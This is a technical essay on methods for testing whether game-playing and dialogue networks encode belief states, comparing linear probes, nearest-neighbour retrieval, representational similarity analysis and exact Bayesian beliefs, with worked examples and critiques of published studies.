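*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) has probes for targets an agent can observe and for targets it has to infer. Haile trained two agents to play Skyjo, a card game in which each player has a grid of 12 cards, mostly face down at first. The cards are worth between −2 and 12 points, and the lowest total wins. The baseline agent uses MuZero, a Google DeepMind method that plans ahead with a learned model of the game. The SkyNet agent adds two training tasks, predicting who will win and how the players will rank, and it adjusts its internal vector to the player whose prospects it is evaluating. At its best, it won 75.3% of 1,000 games against the baseline.

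Both agents receive a description of the table and the last 16 public actions, and compress this input into a vector of 512 numbers. Haile recorded these vectors at 44,179 decisions in 150 games and fitted ridge regressions with five-fold cross-validation, using each fifth of the data in turn as the test set. The regressions covered three sets of vectors: the baseline's, SkyNet's before the adjustment for the player, and SkyNet's after it.

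| Target | Can the agent observe it? | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of face-down cards | yes | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Cards left in the deck | yes | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Sum of the visible cards | yes | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Sum of the player's own face-down cards | no | 0.076 at best |
| Sum of the opponent's face-down cards | no | 0.168 at best |
| True lead in points | no | −1.062 for the baseline, −0.334 for SkyNet |

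The two positive scores for the values of face-down cards both came from SkyNet's adjusted vectors. With the other vectors, the probes did no better than predicting the mean. Testing only the number of face-down cards would have produced a score similar to Zhao and Eskenazi's 0.77, without showing how poorly the same vectors did on the values of those cards.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a milder version of this contrast in a recurrent network that solves puzzles by revising its answer many times. Linear probes could identify from the earliest steps which squares of a Sudoku grid were given in the puzzle. Probes for whether the network's current answer broke a rule became more accurate with further steps, reaching about 90% by the end.

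Haile concludes that the baseline discards the hidden information entirely. A linear probe cannot establish this, and the scores give a reason to doubt it. The average card in a Skyjo deck is worth about 5 points, so eight face-down cards should add up to about 40 on average, and two to about 10. If the number of face-down cards varied evenly between 0 and 10, this rule alone would predict their sum with an $R^2$ of about 0.74. The probes predicted the number of face-down cards quite well from the same vectors, but failed to predict the sum.

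Perhaps the number varied less than this in the recorded games. The probes may also have generalised badly. A score of −1.062 means that their squared errors were about twice as large as those from always predicting the mean. A probe with 512 weights should not generalise this badly when trained on tens of thousands of independent samples, but the 150 games contain far fewer than 44,179 independent examples of hidden cards, because a face-down card keeps its value from one decision to the next.

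The face-down cards also limit how well any player could predict the true total. Suppose that every sample came from a position with exactly four face-down cards and no further clues to their values. A player with a perfect belief state would expect a total of about 20 every time, so a regression of the true total on that expectation would have an $R^2$ of about zero. A low score on the true state can therefore mean either that the network has lost information or that the information was never available. Regression onto the exact belief can distinguish these cases, because that target contains only what a perfect observer could have known.

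## Retrieving similar dialogues by nearest neighbours

Zhao and Eskenazi's other test uses the whole true state at once. They reasoned that if a hidden state approximates a distribution over true states, similar hidden states should come from games in which the users meant similar things. So for each hidden state, they found the most similar ones in their sample and checked how well the true states agreed.

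### How the retrieval works

Each of the 10,000 samples from a checkpoint pairs a hidden state $h_i$ with the 31-slot true state $s_i$ at that moment. To compare hidden states, Zhao and Eskenazi used *cosine similarity*,

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The procedure has four steps:

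1. Take one hidden state as the query and compute its cosine similarity to the others.
2. Keep the five most similar hidden states and look up their true states.
3. For each slot, find the share of the five whose value differs from the query's.
4. Repeat this with every hidden state as the query, and average.

This gives a *retrieval error* for each slot $k$:

$$p_{\text{diff}}(k) = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{n=1}^{5}\mathbb{1}\left[s_{i,n}(k)\neq s_i(k)\right]$$

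Here $s_{i,n}$ is the true state of the $n$th neighbour of query $i$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the values differ and 0 if they agree. The search must exclude the query itself. Otherwise one of the five neighbours would always match, and the error would be about a fifth too low.

A small example has hidden states of two numbers, three slots, and three neighbours instead of five.

| Sample | Hidden state | Cosine with query | Male? | Artist? | Born in USA? |
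|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.3, 0.4) | | yes | no | not asked |
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | yes | no | not asked |
| B | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.96 | yes | yes | not asked |
| C | (0, 0.5) | 0.80 | yes | no | yes |
| D | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 | no | not asked | not asked |

The three nearest neighbours are A, B and C. All match the query on "male", so the error for that slot is 0. B differs on "artist" and C differs on "born in USA", so each of those slots has an error of 1/3.

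Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so sample A counts as identical to the query although its hidden state is twice as long. If a network encoded confidence in the length of its hidden state, this test would discard that information.

Zhao and Eskenazi found that the retrieval error fell between the checkpoints at 20,000 and 50,000 steps, and again by 100,000. They wrote that this "confirms our assumption" that the hidden state approximates the belief state. That claim is too strong, because several simpler kinds of memory would also produce a falling error during training.

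### The chance level

Neighbours picked at random would also agree with the query some of the time. If a value $v$ fills a slot in a share $p_v$ of the samples, two random samples both have that value with probability $p_v^2$. They agree with probability $\sum_v p_v^2$, so the chance level of the error is

$$1 - \sum_v p_v^2$$

The table gives this calculation for a question the agent rarely asks and one it asks often. The last column shows what an observed error of 0.15 would amount to in each case.

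| Slot | Shares of the four values | Chance error | An error of 0.15 is below chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely asked | 90%, 5%, 4%, 1% | 0.186 | 19% |
| Often asked | 50%, 25%, 20%, 5% | 0.645 | 77% |

The same raw error is a weak result for one slot and a strong one for the other. Zhao and Eskenazi report no chance levels for comparison, and these levels may have changed between checkpoints as the games changed.

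An error below chance can also be unimpressive. For the rarely asked slot, always answering "not yet asked", without using the hidden states, would be wrong only 10% of the time, which is lower than a retrieval error of 0.15. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the retrieval error scores each neighbour separately. A fairer comparison would score only the most common value among the five neighbours.

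### Neighbours from the same game

Nearby turns in the same game have almost the same true state, so they make easy matches. If each sample follows one question, two samples that are $m$ questions apart in the same game differ in at most $m$ of the 31 slots. Suppose a query's five nearest neighbours are the two samples before it and the three after it. They differ from the query in at most $2+1+1+2+3 = 9$ of the $5 \times 31 = 155$ slot comparisons, an average error of at most 0.058.

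A network could achieve this without learning what any reply means. Recurrent networks carry much of one hidden state over into the next, so hidden states from neighbouring turns tend to be similar. Suppose a user says "uh, not a whole lot" early in a game, and the network keeps a trace of those unusual words in every later hidden state without having learned that they mean no. Retrieval would then return samples from the same game, whose true states match regardless of what the network has learned.

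The chance level does not reveal the problem, because it describes almost only pairs from different games. With about 20 samples per game, a random neighbour comes from the query's own game only about once in 500 draws. Zhao and Eskenazi do not report excluding neighbours from the same game.

Brain imaging has almost the same problem. In *Temporal confounds emulate multivariate fMRI measures of perceptual learning*, Milne, Staeubli and colleagues (2026) studied black-and-white images that most people cannot recognise until they see the original photograph. Recognition rose from 34% to 91% after people saw the photograph. Earlier studies had reported that the brain's response to the black-and-white version also became more like its response to the photograph.

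Milne and colleagues tried four orders of presentation, with four people each. The effect was strongest when the photograph and the second viewing were always in the same scanner run and the first viewing was in an earlier one. It appeared in visual cortex, but also in primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and should not respond to what a picture shows. Any two responses from the same run were similar, whatever the images were. When they measured the similarity between different images with the same timing and subtracted it, the learning effect disappeared from both regions, though visual cortex still carried information about which image a person had seen.

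The simplest fix is to search for neighbours only in other games. Imaging researchers do the equivalent when they exclude pairs from the same scanner run. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, kept 210,205 of 258,840 pairs of responses this way, and *Flexing the principal gradient of the cerebral cortex* uses the same exclusion.

As a similar precaution, the training and test data for the regression on guess counts should be split by game. If Zhao and Eskenazi split their samples at random, nearly every game contributed to both sets, so the test samples were not really new. Error bars should also come from resampling whole games.

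### When a turn counter looks like state tracking

Even with the same game excluded, neighbours could have similar true states just because they come from similar points in their games. Most slots in a typical true state are "not yet asked", and which ones have been asked depends on how far the game has gone. A greedy agent opens every game with the same question because its first input never varies. If it also asked the remaining questions in a fixed order, the turn number alone would determine which slots were "not yet asked".

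To see how much this could matter, suppose an agent always asks the same ten questions in the same order, and users answer yes or no with equal probability. The experimenter records one sample after each question. If the hidden state encodes only the number of questions asked, each sample's nearest neighbours in other games come from the same turn. After $t$ questions, the $31 - t$ unasked slots always match and the $t$ answered ones match half the time, so the average error is $t/62$. The average over the ten turns is 0.089.

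The chance level for the same samples is 0.169. (If the agent has asked about a slot in a share $a$ of the samples, the chance error for that slot is $2a - 1.5a^2$, and $a$ falls from 1 for the first question to 0.1 for the tenth.) The turn counter nearly halves the error without storing any of the user's answers.

Hybrid-RL was not this rigid, as it could choose its questions based on earlier replies. But the regression had already shown that later checkpoints recorded the number of guesses more accurately, and this number also rises as the game goes on. The rising $R^2$ and the falling retrieval error may therefore both be partly due to a hidden state that better reflects how far the game has gone at later checkpoints.

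The experimenter can fix this with a stricter chance level, by comparing the retrieved neighbours with random samples drawn only from other games at the same turn. In the example, that level is 0.089, and the turn counter does no better. Matching on the exact set of questions asked is stricter still, because the agent chose those questions itself, and matching on them leaves only the meaning of the replies to get right. This may be a little too strict for an agent that adapts, because its choice of questions depends partly on the answers.

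### When a few directions dominate

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each entry of the two vectors, so entries with large values can outweigh all the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured each entry's contribution in four language models whose internal vectors had 768 entries. In two layers of a model called XLNet, a single entry supplied more than 99% of the average similarity between randomly chosen words. When they removed one entry from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones, which had therefore depended almost entirely on that entry.

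Setting the entries that dominated the similarities to zero barely changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2. Many of these entries responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text, much as a turn counter responds to the stage of a game.

Timkey and van Schijndel tried several repairs and judged them by how well the resulting similarities agreed with human ratings of word pairs. Standardising each entry, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, worked best. Replacing the values in each vector with their ranks also helped. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant entries also varied widely.

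Each entry of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so no single entry can outweigh the other 255 in this way, but a large group of entries that rise and fall together can. Suppose 100 entries follow the turn number and five encode whether the person is male. Nearest neighbours will mostly match on the turn number, and standardising doesn't help, because the 100 entries still outnumber the five.

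Another correction that Timkey and van Schijndel tested suits this case better. It subtracts the mean and removes the few directions along which the vectors vary most. This would remove the shared movement of the 100 entries, but also anything else that lay along those directions. *Whitening*, which rescales every direction to the same variance, keeps them all but magnifies the ones that contain little except noise. In simulations reported in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025), whitening made a similarity-based method less accurate under all three ways of generating the data. No single correction is safe in every case, so it makes sense to report the retrieval error under more than one.

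### What retrieval offers that regression does not

Retrieval requires the experimenter to choose a similarity measure and a number of neighbours, but there are no weights to train and no penalty to set. A low error therefore cannot come from a flexible probe that has learned the task itself. Retrieval also handles all 31 slots and their four unordered values in one pass, whereas a regression would need a separate target for each.

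Nearest-neighbour retrieval can also detect a quantity stored along a curve, which is difficult for a linear regression. Retrieval requires only that nearby points on the curve have similar values.

The experimenter still decides in advance which slots to compare. *InversionView* (2024) describes a later, related method that relaxes this requirement. A decoder is trained to generate inputs whose internal vectors would be close to a given vector, and the experimenter then looks for what those inputs have in common. The method also sets a limit on distance, whereas a search for five neighbours always returns five, however far away they are.

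Retrieval weights information by how much of the hidden state's variation it accounts for. Retrieval will therefore miss a quantity encoded in a direction that varies only slightly, even if the network depends on that quantity. A regression can still find it, provided the penalty is not too strong.

Networks do represent some features much more weakly than others. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, an easy one that was linear in the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. It classified new inputs perfectly on both, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and the gap narrowed when the network was trained on the hard feature before the easy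 one.

An agent trained to play Twenty Questions might store and use the meaning of an answer like "uh, not a whole lot" even if its nearest neighbours matched mainly on the turn number, which is easier to track. A high retrieval error is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. A falling error may mean that the answers account for more of the variation in the hidden state than before, even if the network stored them all along.

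### Comparing all pairwise distances

Retrieval uses only a tiny part of the geometry. Among 10,000 samples there are about 50 million pairs, and five neighbours per query amount to 50,000 comparisons, or 0.1% of that number. An alternative is to use every pair, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed in *Representational similarity analysis* for comparing brain activity with computational models. The method, usually shortened to RSA, has since spread to neural networks.

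For the Twenty Questions agent, the experimenter would compute the distance between every two hidden states and between the corresponding true states, then correlate the two lists of distances. The distance between two true states could be the number of slots in which they differ. Like retrieval, this method needs no fitted map from one space to the other. *Representational geometry* gives this as the method's main convenience, since a voxel in a brain scan has no obvious counterpart among the units of a model.

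RSA and retrieval can lead to different conclusions about the same vectors. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used both on eight language models and 5,000 nouns in *From Associations to Activations*. They estimated how closely each model associated the nouns from its behaviour in two tasks. In one task, the model picked the two words from a list of 16 that were most related to a cue, and in the other it freely named five associations. They then compared these estimates with the similarities between the model's internal vectors, after subtracting the mean vector so that a shared direction would not dominate.

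| Behaviour compared with the internal vectors | Correlation over word pairs (RSA) | Shared words among the 5 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list | 0.43 | 20% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 18% |

Over all pairs, choosing from a list matched the internal vectors far better than free association did. Among the nearest neighbours, the two were almost level. Free association seems to reveal a word's closest relations about as well, but says little about how the more distant words are arranged. (Two random lists of five would share about 0.1% of their words, so even 18% is a long way above chance.)

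For a belief state, the distances between dissimilar dialogues also matter, and retrieval error doesn't measure them. A game in which the user meant yes to ten questions should be further from one in which they meant no to all ten than from one in which only two answers differ. However, true states probably differ most between early and late turns, so a turn counter could do even better on RSA than on retrieval.

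The correlation can be adjusted for this. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, faced a similar difficulty with a network trained to match spoken captions to pictures. Its internal vectors were similar for captions that sounded alike, but such captions often describe similar pictures. They therefore predicted the similarity in sound $Y$ from the similarity of the pictures $Z$, added the similarity of the internal vectors $X$, and measured how far the squared error $e$ fell:

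$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{e_{Z} - e_{X+Z}}{e_{Z}}$$

The internal vectors in the network's upper recurrent layers still improved the prediction substantially. For the dialogue agent, $Y$ would be the similarity of the true states, $X$ the similarity of the hidden states, and $Z$ the closeness in turn number.

Using every pair also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each sample appears in 9,999 pairs. Chrupała and colleagues avoided this by using each item in only one pair. They also found that, in one case, RSA failed to detect information that a fitted classifier could recover. The classifier identified the current speech sound from a single time step of a speech-recognition transformer much better after the transformer was trained than before. RSA on single time steps gave low correlations that differed little between the trained and untrained networks.

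RSA results also depend on how the experimenter prepares the data. Leutenegger had earlier reported that a network with random weights resembled activity in primary visual cortex more closely than a trained one did. Leutenegger later reran the comparison in 28 ways with the same brain data. The untrained network was clearly ahead in five, the trained one was clearly ahead in nine, and there was no clear difference in the other 14. Most of the untrained network's original lead came from a pattern of activity common to all the images, and removing that pattern cut the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. A ridge regression on the same data favoured the trained network throughout.

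The order of events can also create structure. *Representational structure or task structure?* describes an experiment in which 16 conditions followed one another with fixed probabilities. Standard RSA produced a highly regular pattern of similarities that reflected this order, and it produced nearly the same pattern when the "brain activity" was pure white noise. The activity patterns in that study were estimated by regression. A network's hidden states can be recorded exactly, so the error would not arise in the same way. But a similarity matrix that mirrors the task is not enough to show that a system represents the task.

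### A dialogue system that replied by its neighbours

Gangadharaiah, Narayanaswamy and Elkan (2018) put nearest neighbours in hidden-state space to practical use in *Achieving Fluency and Coherency in Task-oriented Dialog*. They had 1,000 customer-support chats about one kind of account problem. They trained an LSTM-based network to write the agent's replies, but it tended to produce short, ungrammatical ones, such as "i you sorry you while and you will issued".

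They therefore kept the network but stopped using the text it generated. For every agent reply in the training chats, they stored the network's hidden state, which they called a belief state, together with what the human agent did next. In a new chat, the system found the stored hidden state nearest to the current one and repeated that agent's action, which could be a message or a command to an external system, such as cancelling a charge. The queries came from separate test chats, so no neighbour could come from the same conversation.

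The table gives three of their measures. BLEU measures how much the system's wording overlaps with the human agent's. Recall is the share of the necessary commands that the system attempted, and the last column gives the share it got exactly right.

| System | BLEU | Recall of commands | Commands exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network writes the reply | 9.91 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbour | 16.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
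| Hybrid | 17.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

The hybrid used the network's output whenever the network predicted a command and the neighbour's reply otherwise.

The higher BLEU score partly reflects style, since people wrote the neighbours' replies and support agents often follow a script. But the score would hardly have risen so much if the neighbours had come from unrelated points in other conversations, so the hidden states did group similar moments together.

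Commands depend on details, such as whether the agent has already cancelled the charge, and the neighbours did much worse on commands than the network that produced the hidden states. The network's output layers could evidently use information that had little influence on which hidden states were closest. Gangadharaiah and colleagues also noticed that the neighbour approach repeated itself, for example issuing the same refund command on two successive turns.

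Their raw scores for deciding whether to issue a command at all are also misleading. The nearest-neighbour system was right 86% of the time and the network 81%. But the reported precision and recall imply that only about 11% of turns needed a command, so a system that never issued one would have been right about 89% of the time.

### How low the error can go

Even with every repair, a perfect belief state would leave some retrieval error, just as it could not predict the exact total of the face-down cards in Skyjo. For example, if a hedged reply leaves an ideal player 75% sure of a yes in each of two games, the two users' intended answers differ with probability $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.375$.

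The test is also poor at detecting whether a network stores uncertainty at all. Suppose half the replies leave an ideal player 75% sure of the answer and the other half leave it 95% sure, with yes and no equally common. If a network stores the exact probability, each dialogue's nearest neighbours share that probability, so the error is 0.375 for the 75% replies and $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$ for the 95% replies, or 0.235 on average.

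Another network stores only the likelier answer. Its neighbours mix doubtful and clear replies, and the likelier answer is right 85% of the time in this mixture, so its error is $2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.255$, compared with a chance level of 0.5. Losing all information about uncertainty raises the error by only 0.02, which would be hard to notice in a sample of 500 games.

Comparing the neighbours' exact probabilities with the query's, instead of comparing their true answers, would distinguish the two networks. In the network that stores probabilities, every neighbour would have the same probability as the query, but in the other network half of them would have a different one.

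## Comparing hidden states with the exact Bayesian belief

Both 2016 tests compare hidden states with facts, but two games can share all of these facts and still require different beliefs. A user who says "yes" and one who says "Yes I think so" may both mean yes, but an ideal player would be almost certain in one game and fairly unsure in the other. To distinguish a belief from a best guess, the experimenter needs a target that includes this uncertainty. The experimenter can calculate one from Zhao and Eskenazi's simulator.

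### The exact belief over 100 people

The calculation starts from 100 equally likely people and six attributes, each with a 5% chance of being unknown to the user throughout the game. Let $c_k(p)$ be the correct answer to question $k$ for person $p$, and let $q(u \mid v)$ be the frequency of the expression $u$ in the pool for intent $v$ (yes, no or unknown). After the replies $u_1, u_2, \ldots$, the exact belief in person $p$ is proportional to

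$$\prod_{\text{attributes}} \left[\, 0.95 \prod_{k} q(u_k \mid c_k(p)) \;+\; 0.05 \prod_{k} q(u_k \mid \text{unknown}) \right]$$

where $k$ runs over the questions asked so far about the attribute. The two terms in the bracket cover the cases where the user knows the attribute and where they don't. The agent's choice of questions drops out, because it depends only on what the agent has already seen.

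There are only $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$ combinations of a person and a set of unknown attributes, so a computer can list them all. Each combination fixes the answer to all 31 questions, so the list also gives a probability for every value of every slot.

Suppose again that 60 of the 100 people are men, and that the agent asks "Is this person male?" Suppose also that a plain "yes" makes up 20% of the "yes" pool, 0.1% of the "no" pool and none of the "unknown" pool, while "Yes I think so" makes up 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.2%. (These frequencies are invented, but the real ones come with the simulator.)

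| Reply | User means yes | User means no | User doesn't know | Person is male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 57% | 38% | 5% | 60% |
| "Yes" | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| "Yes I think so" | 78% | 17% | 5% | 81% |

Later replies can change these numbers. If the agent then asks "Is this person female?" and receives a plain "no", the probability that the earlier "Yes I think so" meant yes rises from 78% to nearly 100%, even though the earlier question has not come up again. A network that stored an answer and a fixed confidence when the reply arrived would not make this revision.

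The exact Bayesian belief has to be calculated from the same information the network receives. The bag of bigrams drops the order of the word pairs, so any two expressions with the same pairs should be treated as identical. The input also records that the agent made a guess, but not whom it named. Someone reading the game log can rule that person out, but the network may not be able to. An experimenter who calculated the belief from the full log would wrongly conclude that the network had lost information it never received.

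### Pairs of games that differ only in ambiguity

The simplest way to use the exact belief is to build matched pairs of games. The experimenter fixes the person, the questions and the agent's entries in the query hypothesis, then runs the game twice, changing one reply from "yes" to "Yes I think so". The true state, the number of guesses and the turn number match at every step, so neither a turn counter nor a list of best guesses can produce a difference between the hidden states.

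Different wording can still explain a difference between the hidden states, because the two replies contain different bigrams and the hidden state may carry traces of them unrelated to doubt. So the experimenter also needs pairs in which the wording changes but the evidence does not, such as two equally firm expressions. An even better check is to train a decoder on other games to predict the exact probability, then apply it to both runs. If the network tracks the belief, the decoded probability of "yes" should fall from about 99.7% to about 78% between the two runs, and it should stay the same when one firm expression replaces an equally firm one.

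When the reply arrives, the network has its words as input and must produce an entry from them, so the hidden states of the two runs will almost certainly differ at that step. One step later, the network receives its own entry, "yes", in both runs. It is a much harder test to check whether the hidden states still differ in the right way five questions after that, because nothing in the later input would indicate that the reply was doubtful.

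### What a decoder trained on facts can recover

An experimenter can also estimate a distribution from hidden states without ever showing the decoder one. The trick is to train the decoder on the true states but let it output probabilities, and to score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Call its output $q(s \mid h)$. On average over games,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(s \mid h)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log P(s \mid h)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log b(s)\right]$$

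where $P(s \mid h)$ is how often the true state is $s$ when the hidden state is $h$, and $b$ is the exact belief.

The left-hand inequality holds because overstating or understating a frequency always lowers the average log score. If the truth is "yes" in 75% of the games with a certain hidden state, a decoder that outputs 0.75 scores higher on average than one that outputs 0.7 or 0.8. Training therefore pushes the decoder towards $P(s \mid h)$. The right-hand inequality holds because the network computes $h$ from the history, so $h$ cannot be more informative than the history. The exact belief therefore gives the highest possible average score, which the network can reach only if its hidden state preserves everything the history reveals about $s$.

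Suppose, as before, that half the replies leave an ideal player 75% sure and half leave it 95% sure, with yes and no equally common. One network stores the exact probability, and another stores only the more likely answer. The table gives each network's best possible scores, with log scores in bits.

| Measure | Exact probability | Likelier answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in decoding the true answer | 85% | 85% |
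| $R^2$ for the true answer, coded 0 or 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Average log score (a coin toss scores −1) | −0.549 | −0.610 |
| $R^2$ for the exact belief | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| $R^2$ for the exact belief, among games where "yes" is likelier | 1.00 | 0 |

Accuracy cannot distinguish the two networks. The $R^2$ for the true answer is low even for the perfect network, because of the same ceiling that limited the Skyjo probes. The log score does distinguish them, and because its ceiling of −0.549 is known, the experimenter can tell a shortfall in the network or the decoder from uncertainty that no player could remove.

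The last two rows show that the obvious remedy, regression onto the exact belief, can mislead. It reaches an $R^2$ of 0.92 even for a network that has discarded all information about its uncertainty, because most of the variation in the belief is between "probably yes" and "probably no". A high $R^2$ against a belief is convincing only if it stays high among games that share the same best guess.

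### Predictions are linear in the belief, but storage need not be

Most published comparisons with exact beliefs use linear regression, and there is an argument for expecting it to work. If the agent asks about a person's sex, the probability of a given reply is an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief:

$$\Pr(o \mid \text{history}, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, \Pr(o \mid s, a)$$

In the four-person game, 30% of users who mean yes and 10% of those who mean no give the hedged yes, so the probability of hearing it is $0.1 + 0.2\,b(\text{male})$, which is linear in the belief. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent World Beliefs* that the same holds for the probability of any later event over a finite number of steps, provided the policy stays fixed. The argument is the same as the one showing that the value of a fixed plan is linear in the belief.

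The predictions are linear in the belief, but the belief may be a nonlinear function of the internal vector. A network could therefore hold a belief in its internal vectors that a linear probe cannot recover, contrary to what they infer.

Their example, about which of two biased coins someone is tossing, has this feature. Each toss adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and they assume that the network stores this running total along one direction. In the four-person game, each further hedged yes would add 1.10 to the log-odds, while the probability of "male" would go from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96. Under that assumption, a linear regression would fit the log-odds perfectly but not the probability, so it makes sense to try both.

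Kamel and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained on more than two million simulated hands of poker. They probed for the strength of a player's hand, which follows from cards the model can see, and for the player's chance of winning, with the opponents' cards masked. A linear probe identified the type of hand about 80% of the time and a small neural network about 98%. For the chance of winning, a nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the target and accounted for about a third of its variance. The chance of winning is also a single number, so very different beliefs about the opponents' cards can produce the same value.

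The Twenty Questions agent has even less reason to store its belief linearly. The best plan depends on the belief, so the Q-value of an action is the maximum of many linear functions of the belief, one for each plan, and is therefore nonlinear. The nonlinear layer in the agent's heads has to compute this function anyway, and it could decode a nonlinearly stored belief at the same time.

### Networks trained to predict symbols

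Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, ran the comparison on small transformers. They trained the transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from *hidden Markov models*, machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. The researchers knew each machine's probabilities and could calculate the exact belief after any sequence, while the transformers saw only the symbols.

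An LSTM carries one hidden state from step to step, whereas a transformer builds up a vector at each position in the sequence, called the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from this vector to the exact belief.

One machine, Mess3, has three hidden states. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners, and the beliefs that arise from Mess3 form an intricate fractal. The regression recovered this pattern, including its finer structure, from the 64 numbers of the final layer. A network that stored only the most likely state could not have produced the pattern, because it would give only three points. A regression fitted on 20% of the sequences also recovered the pattern on the rest. When the beliefs were shuffled among the sequences, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle.

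Mess3's next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so a network that represented only its next prediction would give the same picture as one that tracked the belief. The other machine, Random-Random-XOR, distinguishes these cases. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. For an observer who knows that a new group has just begun, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third.

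This machine produces 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues used regression to recover the beliefs from the transformer, then measured the distance between every pair. The true distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the recovered distances ($R^2 = 0.95$), while the distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions between beliefs that were unnecessary for predicting the next symbol.

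No single layer of the network contained the full set of beliefs, and the regression succeeded only when it received the vectors from every layer together. Distinctions that no longer affect the next symbol can disappear before the final layer. An experimenter who tested only the final layer would have wrongly concluded that the network had no belief.

The linear result was not inevitable, since Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without storing the belief linearly. They also did not test whether the trained transformers perform anything like a Bayes update or arrive at the right values some other way. Their machines have between three and five hidden states, while the Twenty Questions simulator has thousands of combinations.

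The 2016 agent is an LSTM, so the closer comparison is Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained LSTMs, plain recurrent networks, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and transformers to predict symbols from four sources. Each network had four layers with 64 numbers per layer and saw sequences of eight symbols. A linear map closely recovered the exact beliefs from all four kinds of trained network, but did so poorly from networks with random weights.

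The title refers to the sources; the networks were conventional. A small model that uses the mathematics of quantum states can generate some sequences of ordinary symbols that no finite hidden Markov model can. These sources are useful for testing belief tracking because a network could plausibly track an approximation based on only the last three symbols instead of the exact belief. For one source, that approximation has 64 states, as many as there are numbers in a layer.

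Riechers and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of beliefs and compared it with the similarity recovered from the networks. For the LSTM and the transformer, $R^2$ was between 0.99 and 1.00 with the exact beliefs from the smallest model. With beliefs from the three-symbol approximation, it was between 0.42 and 0.56 for the source with 64 states, so a target with many dimensions was not enough for a good fit.

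Riechers and colleagues computed these similarities after fitting a regression that picks out the directions related to the belief, whereas Zhao and Eskenazi compared raw hidden states for retrieval. An LSTM could therefore score close to 1 on the regression-based measure and still have misleading nearest neighbours, if something like a turn counter accounted for most of the variation in its raw hidden states.

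### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Symbol machines are very different from conversation, where the exact belief normally can't be computed. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, generated readable text with a known posterior. As a language model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea nudged its internal vectors in one of eight unrelated directions, each of which slightly changed its choice of words. The active direction was the hidden state. It stayed the same from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next with probability 0.95, and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

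Each token depended only on the visible text and the active direction, so an ideal observer who knew the ring and the writer's word probabilities could calculate the exact belief. The inference was still hard, because each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the direction changed roughly every 20 tokens. The observer therefore got one or two nats between changes, while picking one state out of eight takes about 2.1. The ideal observer's best guess was right 76% of the time.

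Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on the documents and fitted a ridge regression from its internal vectors to the exact belief. The table compares this transformer with a control network trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability. Jerpelea tested both networks on documents from the ring.

| Network | $R^2$ for the exact belief | Best guess correct |
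|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| Trained on uniform jumps | 0.41 | 52% |
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76% |

Most of the $R^2$ of 0.49 therefore does not depend on information about which states follow which. The remaining 0.08 apparently does, since the two networks scored the same before the first change of direction in a document, when information about the ring does not help even the ideal observer.

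Tracking the eight states was also useful for predicting the control network's training text, so that network may have encoded a reasonable belief based on a wrong assumption about how the states change. The gap of 0.08 measures knowledge of the ring. It is unclear how much of the other 0.41 reflects graded uncertainty and how much reflects a best guess, since a best guess alone can produce a substantial $R^2$.

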